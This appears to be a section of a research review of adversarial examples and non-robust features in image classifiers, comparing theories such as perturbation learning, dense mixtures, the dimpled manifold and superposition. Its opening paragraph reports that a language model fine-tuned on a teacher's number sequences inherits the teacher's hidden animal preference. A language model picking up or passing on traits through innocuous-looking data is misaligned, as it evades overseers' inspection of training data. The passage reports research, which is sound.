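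In language models, a student can pick up a teacher's preference without shared initialization, but the transfer is much weaker. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers to prefer a particular animal, had them generate sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned students on those sequences. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, the student preferred the animal more strongly than any control student did in 97% of training runs. Among those runs, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of runs exceeded every control, with a median increase of 0.8 percentage points.

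Neither proof of perturbation learning requires the two networks to share starting weights. In the paper on wide networks, Kumano and colleagues draw the two sets of starting weights independently. In the paper on nearly orthogonal data, the final decision boundary does not depend on the starting weights.

The difference probably depends on where the information is stored. The digit teacher's extra outputs are random combinations of its hidden units, so they are of little use to a student with different random weights. In the two proofs, a perturbation is largely a sum of training images in pixel space, so any network that takes the same kind of image can relate it to a clean one. Wallace's clothing experiment also worked with a freshly initialized network, since the labels "0" to "9" stand for the same digits in both networks.

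## Do other explanations of adversarial examples predict the same result?

Kumano and colleagues explain perturbation learning by showing that perturbations are weighted sums of labeled training images. Several other theories address why small perturbations fool networks at all. Most cover relabeling briefly or not at all, so predicting the second network's behavior usually requires extending a theory beyond what its authors proved or tested.

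### Dense mixtures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, trace vulnerability to a small component that standard training adds to the hidden units. Their inputs have the form

x = Mz + ξ

The columns M_1 to M_d of M are perpendicular directions that represent features, z lists how strongly each feature is present, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d entries of z are nonzero, with k below √d, so each input contains few features. The label is the sign of ⟨w\*, z⟩, where all entries of w\* have similar sizes, so every feature counts about equally towards the label.

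They prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained on such data learns the features. Many hidden units end up with weights roughly proportional to

M_j + (k/d) Σ w\*_i M_i

The first term is a single feature, and the sum over the other features is called a dense mixture. A clean input contains few features and hardly correlates with the mixture. A perturbation along the mixture changes every feature slightly and affects the mixture about √d times as much as a clean input of the same length. The trained network classifies nearly all clean inputs correctly. Yet even with more training data, a perturbation slightly shorter than 1/√k fools it on nearly all of them, although noiseless inputs have a length of about 1.

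Mixtures build up because gradient descent adds any direction that correlates with the label on average. The product y⟨w\*, z⟩ is never negative, so training keeps adding a little of Mw\* to the hidden units. Adversarial training removes the mixtures while barely changing the weights, and the paper's title calls this "purification". In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to more than 42%, and most units kept nearly the same direction.

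The direction Mw\* depends on the data, not on a network's starting weights, so a perturbation along it fools any network trained in this way. This is how Allen-Zhu and Li explain transfer. They discuss relabeling only in a footnote, where they conjecture that adding dense mixtures to the training data would resemble the approach of Ilyas and colleagues.

Their data model supports a more definite prediction, although they do not derive it. Suppose the entries of w\* are all +1 or −1, ⟨w\*, z⟩ is roughly normal with variance 1, and the noise contributes the same variance along Mw\*. A linear classifier with weights Mw\* then classifies 75% of clean inputs correctly, so this direction is a useful feature. It is also non-robust, because with d = 3,072, a perturbation of length 0.015, about 1% of the length of an input, is enough to reverse the feature's average correlation with the label.

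If we flip every label and perturb each input by 0.1 along Mw\* towards its new label, the classifier with weights Mw\* fits more than 99.9% of the flipped labels and still classifies 75% of clean inputs correctly. The attack moves each feature by only about 0.002. This data model therefore contains the conflict that made the deterministic experiment surprising. But a ReLU network could also fit the flipped labels by learning the visible features with the wrong sign, and the theorems do not establish which solution training would reach.

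The dense-mixture and weighted-sum explanations largely agree. In this simplified version, Mw\* points in the same direction as the average of yx over the data, which is the direction that the averaging rule learns, so both explanations attribute what the second network learns to the same vector. The dense-mixture theorem also shows that this vector can remain in a network that has learned better features, a case that neither proof by Kumano and colleagues covers.

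### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, observe that natural images lie on a low-dimensional sheet, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. They propose that training first moves the decision boundary close to the sheet (the clinging phase), then bends the boundary slightly so that each training image lies on the correct side (the dimpling phase). These dimples can stay shallow if the network's output changes steeply at right angles to the sheet. Every image then lies close to the boundary, and the shortest path across the boundary leads off the sheet.

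They observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line or a plane. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. They also used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to approximate the sheet, and split perturbations into parts along it and off it. In their examples, the part off the sheet was almost enough by itself to change the prediction. The part along the sheet barely affected the output but looked meaningful. For example, it turned grass blue when the target was "ship".

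Unlike the other accounts, this one includes a worked explanation of the relabeling experiment. Shamir and colleagues consider two classes, cats and guacamoles, with every label flipped. In their example, the sheet is at height 0, and the first network classifies everything above its boundary as a cat.

1. The first network's boundary passes at height −ε under the cats and at +ε over the guacamoles. (Here ε is the depth of a dimple, not the perturbation budget.)
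2. The attack moves cats down to −2ε, where they receive the label "guacamole", and guacamoles up to +2ε, where they receive the label "cat".
3. The second network's boundary clings to the shifted images and then bends by ε to the correct side of each.
4. The new boundary therefore lies at −ε under the original cats and at +ε over the original guacamoles, just like the first one.

Clean cats lie above this boundary, so the second network classifies them correctly. The argument is consistent, but it depends on the depth of the new dimples. Suppose the second boundary lies at distance a from the shifted images instead of ε. The network then classifies clean images correctly only if a is below 2ε. If a is above 2ε, the boundary bends the other way and the network relies on the misleading visible content. If a equals 2ε, the boundary is flat at height 0 and passes through the clean images, so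 it doesn't place them in either class. This flat boundary fits all the new labels, needs no dimples and lies twice as far from the training images as the one in the argument. There is no clear reason in the model why training would not produce it.

This explanation does not cover random relabeling, which is harder to account for. If every attack moves an image by 2ε, images labeled "cat" end up at +2ε and images labeled "guacamole" at −2ε, whether they show cats or guacamoles. A flat boundary at height 0 again fits all of them, and by symmetry the training data don't favor bending it in either direction. Taken literally, the model therefore predicts accuracy at chance. Actual accuracy was far above chance, and higher than with deterministic labels. The small part of the perturbation that lies along the sheet could supply the missing information, but then the explanation no longer depends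 on dimples.

Nakkiran's perturbations are another problem for the cat and guacamole argument. They fool the first network, but a second network trained on the perturbed images learns almost nothing about the true classes. If the argument were right, any shift across the boundary should work, whatever its direction.

Shamir and colleagues say that their account does not necessarily contradict the 2019 one, and they associate directions off the sheet with non-robust features. The two accounts are compatible only if clean images deviate from the sheet in ways that depend on their class. If clean images lay exactly on the sheet, their height above it would not be a useful feature for classifying them. Shamir and colleagues' model also does not explain transfer between networks, which they list as the main open problem.

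### Superposition

Superposition means a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so reading out one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together. Suppose 400 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.025 takes a perturbation of length 0.5 and raises the target's readout by 1. A perturbation of the same length along the target feature alone would raise the readout by only 0.5.

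*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced the superposition explanation and found that vulnerability rises with the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. They varied how often features were active, which changes how many the network stores. Vulnerability and features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99 when attacks were 10% as long as the average input, and adversarial training reduced both.

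They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few learned directions. They interpret the better reconstruction of more robust networks as a sign of less superposition. In the last block of layers, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351.

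The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that other differences between the networks could affect reconstruction. It also cites Bereska and colleagues, who used another measure and found that the number of features can increase as networks become more robust. The survey concludes that controlled examples link superposition to vulnerability, but that the importance of superposition in ordinary deep networks is unresolved.

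Gorton and Lewis discuss relabeling in one sentence and report no experiment on it. They propose that learning carries over to clean data because attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". This does not explain why a network with different starting weights, which may arrange its features differently, would learn anything from another network's interference.

### Would another network learn from the interference?

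Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a setting simple enough to answer this. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, with a direction v_i for class i. The best attack from class s to class t changes the evidence for class i in proportion to

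⟨v_i, v_t − v_s⟩

Attacks found by projected gradient descent matched this formula closely, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

The formula contains only inner products, so rotating all the hidden directions leaves the attack unchanged. Whether an attack transfers between two networks depends on whether the angles between classes are similar in both, which depended on the data. With independent inputs, different starting weights led to different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when inputs tended to be active in pairs, and 98% when correlations among all the classes fixed their order.

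Stevinson and colleagues do not report a relabeling experiment in this setting, but a short calculation gives a prediction. Suppose there are seven classes in two hidden dimensions, with their directions evenly spaced around a circle. With random labels, the original inputs cancel out. Averaged over source classes, the perturbations towards class t change the evidence for each class i in proportion to ⟨v_i, v_t⟩. A second classifier that uses the averaging rule therefore gives class t a score proportional to

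Σ ⟨v_i, v_t⟩ x_i

This is the first network's score for class t. The second classifier copies it regardless of its own starting weights, because the attack has already turned the hidden arrangement into changes to the input.

However, the useful part of the perturbation is the pattern's largest entry, the one for class t itself, which adds real evidence for the target. Without that entry, an input containing evidence for only one class would score 0 for the correct class and 0.62 for each of its two neighbors on the circle, so the second network would always be wrong. In this example, interference helps explain why a small perturbation can fool the first network, but the second network works on clean inputs because of the direct evidence for the target.

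This also suggests that a network can learn from perturbations that rarely transfer to other networks. With independent inputs, the second classifier should learn from the perturbations even though only 5% of them fool another network trained on clean data. Running the relabeling experiment on these synthetic inputs would test this.

Experiments on vision transformers, another type of image classifier, give partial support. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final one and compared the interference between classes with each attack's effect on the classes that were neither its source nor its target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the inserted layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Networks with different starting weights developed similar patterns of interference, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, so a second network might share much of the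 structure that the attack exploits. But according to Shi and colleagues, robustness stayed low at every width, so something other than interference between the ten classes must contribute to the wider networks' vulnerability.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition to non-robust features. In a toy network like that of Gorton and Lewis, 30 features were large (scale 6.0) and 70 were small (scale 0.2). Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four levels of sparsity tested. The attack budget makes this less surprising, since it was about 1 (a tenth of the average input length), several times the largest value a small feature could take. The network only reconstructs its inputs, so no feature predicts a class and the experiment doesn't test relabeling.

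### A mismatch of dimensions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then compute the participation ratio of the samples,

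(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

where the λ_j are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio equals the number of dimensions if all the variances are equal, and 1 if the samples vary in only one direction.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. The researchers conclude that such a network classifies exponentially more images as cats than people would, so any image is close to one that the network classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, but the ratio was still about 250 for the most robust network.

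The sampling method may create part of this correlation. Random noise has equal variance in every direction, which gives the maximum ratio of 3,072. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, the samples remain almost identical to the noise and the ratio stays near that maximum. A high ratio then partly reflects that small changes fool the network.

Salvatore and colleagues discuss non-robust features but not the relabeling experiment, and their measure cannot predict its outcome. They measure the dimension of the set of inputs a network accepts, which is a property of the network under attack, but the outcome also depends on the attack, as Nakkiran's experiment showed. A large set of accepted inputs explains why an attacker can find one nearby, but doesn't determine whether the direction towards it also separates the classes of clean images.

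### Recovering labels from unrelated images

To test whether perturbations carry the labels of individual training images, researchers could give 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images random labels, train a deep network until it memorizes those labels, and then attack only other images. They would train a second network on the perturbed images with random targets and test it on the 1,000 images, which it has never seen. As a control, they would repeat the procedure with different random labels for the same 1,000 images.

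If the weighted-sum explanation extends to deep networks, every training image contributes to the perturbations according to its training label. The second network should then match the labels its own first network memorized more often than it matches those from the control. Kumano and colleagues found this effect in one-hidden-layer networks trained on random images. The other explanations give no reason to expect it. Dense mixtures depend on averages over the whole dataset, and the arrangement of features in superposition depends on correlations in the data. A dimple around a mislabeled image should affect only nearby inputs, and the dimension of a class contains no information about individual labels.

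## Do the proofs confirm the non-robust-feature hypothesis?

The proofs confirm part of the hypothesis for simple networks. It consists of several claims, and proving one doesn't prove the next. The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest, with what each proof by Kumano and colleagues establishes.

| Claim | Proof for nearly orthogonal data | Proof for wide networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations contain class information | Yes | Yes, apart from a random remainder |
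| A new network can learn it | Yes, with random labels | Yes, with random labels, at inputs that meet the conditions |
| What the network learns is useful on clean data | Only if the first network is accurate | Only if the first network is accurate |
| The information is non-robust | No | No |
| Standard networks rely on it | Only for the network in the proof | Only for the network in the proof |
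| It accounts for adversarial examples in general | No | No |

The feature hypothesis goes no further than the features being useful on clean data. The non-robust-feature hypothesis adds that these features are fragile and that networks rely on them. The claim about adversarial examples in general is broader than Ilyas and colleagues intended, although Nakkiran writes that many readers thought they were making it.

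### From class information to accuracy

Both proofs establish the first claim by writing each perturbation as a sum of labeled training images. In the paper on wide networks, Kumano and colleagues add that the sum preserves every image and label only in special cases, such as when the images are orthogonal. Images that overlap can cancel each other out, so how much the sum preserves depends on the data.

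The proofs cover the second claim for random labels, but they don't cover any realistic setting in which perturbed images have deterministic labels. This gap matters because only the experiment with deterministic labels separates non-robust features from robust ones.

The third claim also requires a proof that the first network, which the second imitates, classifies new inputs correctly. This is easy to prove for two well-separated Gaussian classes, but nobody has proved it for deep networks on photographs.

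### Is the information in the proofs fragile?

Kumano and colleagues set this question aside in their first paper. In their second, they state the feature hypothesis without mentioning fragility, and none of the conditions in their theorems refer to fragility.

The 2019 definition still applies to the networks in the proofs. On nearly orthogonal data, the first network effectively uses one feature, the weighted sum F(z). The theorem for real images mainly covers test inputs that correlate weakly with all the training images. For these inputs, F(z) has order √N and the vector q has length of order √(N/d), so their distance from the decision boundary is of order √d. The permitted budget is at most of order √(d/N), which is smaller by a factor of √N. No allowed perturbation can therefore change the sign of F(z) at these inputs, so if the feature is useful at all, it is robust at that budget.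 In this theorem, then, the second network learns from a robust feature.

The theorem for wide networks applies to both robust and non-robust features. For example, the data might be two round Gaussian clouds whose means lie at a distance of order √d from the boundary. With enough dimensions and training examples, typical inputs meet the theorem's conditions whether the perturbation budget is a tenth of that distance, which makes the feature robust, or twice it, which makes the feature non-robust.

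### A sum of pictures is not a fragile pattern

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as highly predictive, brittle and therefore incomprehensible to people. A weighted sum of training images need not be any of these things. If most planes appear against blue sky and most frogs against green leaves, subtracting the frog images from the plane images gives a blurry picture with a blue cast. This picture is too faint to see when it is added to an image at a length of 0.5. If it were amplified, it would still look like a blurry picture, whereas non-robust patterns look like static. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and extracted robust and non-robust features from trained networks. The robust features resembled natural images, while the non-robust ones always resembled noise.

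Showing that a perturbation is a weighted sum of training images also establishes little by itself. Two classes of CIFAR-10 contain 10,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, and with suitable weights these can almost certainly produce any pattern, including static. The theorems are informative because they restrict the weights. With the identity loss, for example, the weights are similar enough in size that the perturbation stays close to the difference between the class averages.

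In the earlier example with one robust and one non-robust feature, the class average was (1, 0.1), so a perturbation of length 0.3 along it moves the robust feature by 0.30 and the non-robust one by 0.03, too little to reverse either. The attack on the likelihood rule, which had weights of (1, 40), changed almost only the non-robust feature. A sum of training images can also point in that direction, but only if some images count far more than others. The general version of the wide-network theorem allows this, because the logistic loss gives more weight to images that are harder for the network to classify. Kumano and colleagues do not work out what the perturbation looks like in that case.

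The theory covers only low-level features, but researchers think attacks on deep networks exploit high-level ones, which further limits how well the proofs support the hypothesis. Kumano and colleagues suggest that a theory of deeper networks might capture more of what perturbations contain.

### Reliance and the wider claim

The networks in the proofs rely on the information in their perturbations, since the attack follows the gradient of the function that makes the decision. The same is true of any attack that uses the gradient, so this reliance doesn't show that a ResNet relies on fragile patterns when it classifies an ordinary photograph.

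As an account of adversarial examples in general, the hypothesis is attractive because it would explain several observations that Kumano and colleagues list: attacks transfer between networks, and robust networks have lower clean accuracy, have gradients that look human-like, and adapt better to new tasks. The last three concern networks trained to resist attacks, and neither proof analyzes such networks. The hypothesis also does not cover attacks that succeed without useful features, such as Nakkiran's, as Crawford and colleagues note and Ilyas and colleagues accept.

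### A definition that fits every dataset

Proving the non-robust part would require a sound definition, and the 2019 definition has two known problems.

Nakkiran calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous because every data distribution has such features under it. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that gives the same value on all real data. Suppose an input number v is exactly +1 for one class and exactly −1 for the other. Define a feature that equals v at those two values, −10 at every other positive value, and +10 at every other negative value. This feature predicts the label perfectly on clean data, but changing v by 0.001 makes it point strongly to the wrong class. It is useful and non-robust, but its fragility comes from allowing any function to count as a feature, not from the data. The definition therefore depends on which functions a classifier can compute.

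The other problem is the mixed feature that Goh described, which adds a robust, useful part to a fragile, useless one. Let v again be the useful part, and let b be the useless part, which is unrelated to the label and has a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature (v + 100b)/√2 has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.71 with the label. An attack of length 0.05 lowers that to about −2.8, so the feature counts as useful and non-robust.

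Engstrom and colleagues replied that the deterministic experiment rules this case out, because a second network trained on such features could not beat chance on clean data. Their reply explains the experiment convincingly, but it shows only that some of the features had a useful fragile part.

It works less well against Nakkiran's objection. If both networks happened to compute the artificial function of v described above, the attack would reverse that function, and the second network could learn it from the relabeled data and would then classify clean data correctly. The dimpled manifold account describes something similar. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the same deterministic set, which counts against this possibility because all five would have had to share the same odd behavior away from real data.

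Ilyas and colleagues concede that their experiments support a stronger and finer-grained claim than their definitions can express. This is a problem for theorists because a theorem about non-robust features, as defined in 2019, could be true for trivial reasons.

### Splitting a wide network into features

One way around the problem is to consider only the features that a particular kind of network uses. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) does this for infinitely wide networks with lazy training, the same setting as Kumano and colleagues' second proof. Such a network depends on its training data only through a kernel K(x, x′), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another.

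The kernel values for all pairs of training images form a square table. Its eigenvectors v_i are patterns across the training set, and each has an eigenvalue κ_i, which determines how quickly the network learns that pattern. After full training with squared loss, the network's output is a sum of features, one per eigenvector:

f_i(x) = (1/κ_i) ⟨v_i, Y⟩ ⟨K(x, X), v_i⟩

Here Y lists the training labels and K(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and the training images. Each f_i takes an image and returns a prediction, so Tsilivis and Kempe could test it like any other classifier. They measured its accuracy on held-out images, first without an attack and then after a one-step attack on that feature alone. They used all ten classes of MNIST (50,000 training images) and the car and plane classes of CIFAR-10 (10,000 images), with several fully connected and convolutional kernels.

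Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust and recognizable. In one car image, the fourth feature seemed to reflect the dominant color and the fifth horizontal edges. Many of the first 100 features, however, predicted the class on clean images but failed under attack, and these looked random. A classifier that kept only the robust features still did not achieve both useful accuracy and robustness.

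Tsilivis and Kempe's result is the most direct evidence that a standard classifier's prediction contains useful but fragile features. These features come from the network itself, unlike Nakkiran's artificial constructions. But Tsilivis and Kempe did not relabel any images, so their result does not show which of these features a second network would learn.

Their decomposition also suggests why the main theorem for wide networks may miss the fragile features. That theorem uses the identity loss, with which a lazy network's output, apart from its starting value, is

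(T_f/N) ⟨K(x, X), Y⟩ = (T_f/N) Σ κ_i f_i(x)

The features are the same, but each is now multiplied by its eigenvalue. The features with the largest eigenvalues, which Tsilivis and Kempe found to be mostly robust, therefore dominate. Squared loss gives the small-eigenvalue features their full weight, but only after long training. If the kernel in the proof behaves like the ones Tsilivis and Kempe tested, the theorem describes a network that relies mainly on robust features.

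Robust and non-robust features may not separate cleanly in deep networks. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. They trained a classifier on data in which only non-robust features were useful, then tested it on images in which only robust features were useful. It scored well above chance, which it should not have done if the two kinds of feature were unrelated.

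### Patterns that only labeled training picks up

Li and colleagues argue that non-robust features are not "real" features because they lose their value when the training method changes. Besides ordinary supervised training, they tried three methods that learn from images without labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to respond similarly to two altered copies of one image.
- Masked image modeling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
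- Diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise.

After applying each of the four methods, they trained a linear classifier on the network's internal responses. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on natural images, and took the lowest of the four ratios as the measure of true usefulness.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for a dataset of robust features and 0.307 for a dataset of non-robust ones. With supervised training alone, the ratios from the 2019 paper's figures were nearly equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. The non-robust ratio dropped more steeply on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, from 0.645 with supervised training to 0.141 with diffusion. The robust ratio fell only from 0.880 to 0.861.

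The way the non-robust data was built partly explains the low scores. Following Ilyas and colleagues, each image starts as an unrelated photograph and is changed slightly until a standard network responds to it much as it does to a training image. The visible object therefore has nothing to do with the label. A method that never sees labels is likely to represent the object and ignore the faint pattern, which leaves the linear classifier little information about the class. A low score shows that these methods overlook the pattern, but the pattern may still predict the class, which is all that "useful" means in the 2019 definition.

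Their experiment on transfer avoids this problem because it starts from natural images. Attacks on one supervised network transferred well to other supervised networks, even across the ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 designs. They transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. So the non-robust features that networks share seem to depend on how the networks were trained as well as on the data. This fits the 2019 paper's remark that useful non-robust features might be learnable only by some networks, but it makes "features of the data" an incomplete description.

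Li and colleagues also weakened a companion result from 2019, in which ordinary training on a dataset of robust features produced a fairly robust network. They tested networks trained on such data against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Accuracy was at most about 12% for supervised networks and 0.23% for contrastive learning. Removing non-robust features from the data, at least by this method, leaves most of the vulnerability.

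### Medical images

Most evidence for useful non-robust features comes from a few datasets of everyday photographs. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the perturbation learning experiment on five medical datasets from the MedMNIST collection, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and CT scans. For each dataset, they trained a WideResNet and attacked the training images it classified correctly, using random target classes and an L∞ budget of 4/255. They then trained a new WideResNet on the perturbed images.

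The second networks beat chance on all five datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, the second network reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 59.24%, against 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, it reached 81.62%, against 50% for guessing.

Because the targets were random, some of the 59.24% may come from leaked robust features, an effect Goh measured in *Robust Feature Leakage*. The two-class result would be stronger evidence if the target always differed from the true class, because every label would then have been flipped and leaked robust features could only have hurt. If a target could also be the true class, the two-class result is as doubtful as the others.

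Mouton and colleagues also asked how much standard networks gain from fragile features, comparing these networks with adversarially trained ones, which should rely mainly on robust features. The standard networks scored 88.55% on PathMNIST and 82.90% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, while the adversarially trained networks scored 76.08% and 72.60%. On copies of the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar damage, the adversarially trained networks did better, scoring 45.78% and 60.90%, while the standard networks fell to 24.89% and 27.72%.

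The gap on clean images suggests that standard networks rely on non-robust features and benefit from them. This evidence is indirect, because adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses. The results on damaged images also qualify the claim that these features are useful, since they predict the class much less well in images that weren't collected and processed like the training set.

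### Clean photographs that mislead standard networks

A feature that predicts the class on average can still indicate the wrong class for a particular image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, all unperturbed, by comparing standard networks with adversarially trained versions of the same design. In their main comparison, the standard ResNet-50 misclassified 2,140 images (4.28%) that the adversarially trained one classified correctly. They call these images jammed. Across six pairs of convolutional networks, between 4.3% and 5.0% of the images were jammed.

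The opposite case, in which the standard network was right and the robust one wrong, was more common, at 5,002 images (10.00%). We would expect this if non-robust features are useful overall but misleading in a minority of cases. The difference between the two cases, 5.7 percentage points, equals the standard network's advantage in accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues filtered out fine detail to test whether it caused the errors. The standard network's accuracy on the jammed images rose from 0% to 31.8%. Stronger filtering lowered its accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the images that only the standard network had classified correctly.

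Both changes could only go in the direction they did, since accuracy cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Any two networks will also disagree on borderline images, where a small alteration can change either network's prediction. Trimming the edges by 2% moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the jammed set and 873 new ones in. Different network designs shared few jammed images, typically less than 15% of their combined total. Comparing two standard networks in the same way would show how many of these errors come from ordinary instability and how many from non-robust features.

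The most informative test for the theory transplanted the fine detail of a jammed image onto a different photograph that both networks classified correctly. Only 0.17% of the hybrids received the jammed image's wrong label. In the proof for nearly orthogonal data, by contrast, one fixed pattern pushes every image towards the same class. If fine detail did mislead the standard network, its effect depended on the image it came from, as in the four-cluster example for wide networks, where a perturbation was informative only together with its own image.
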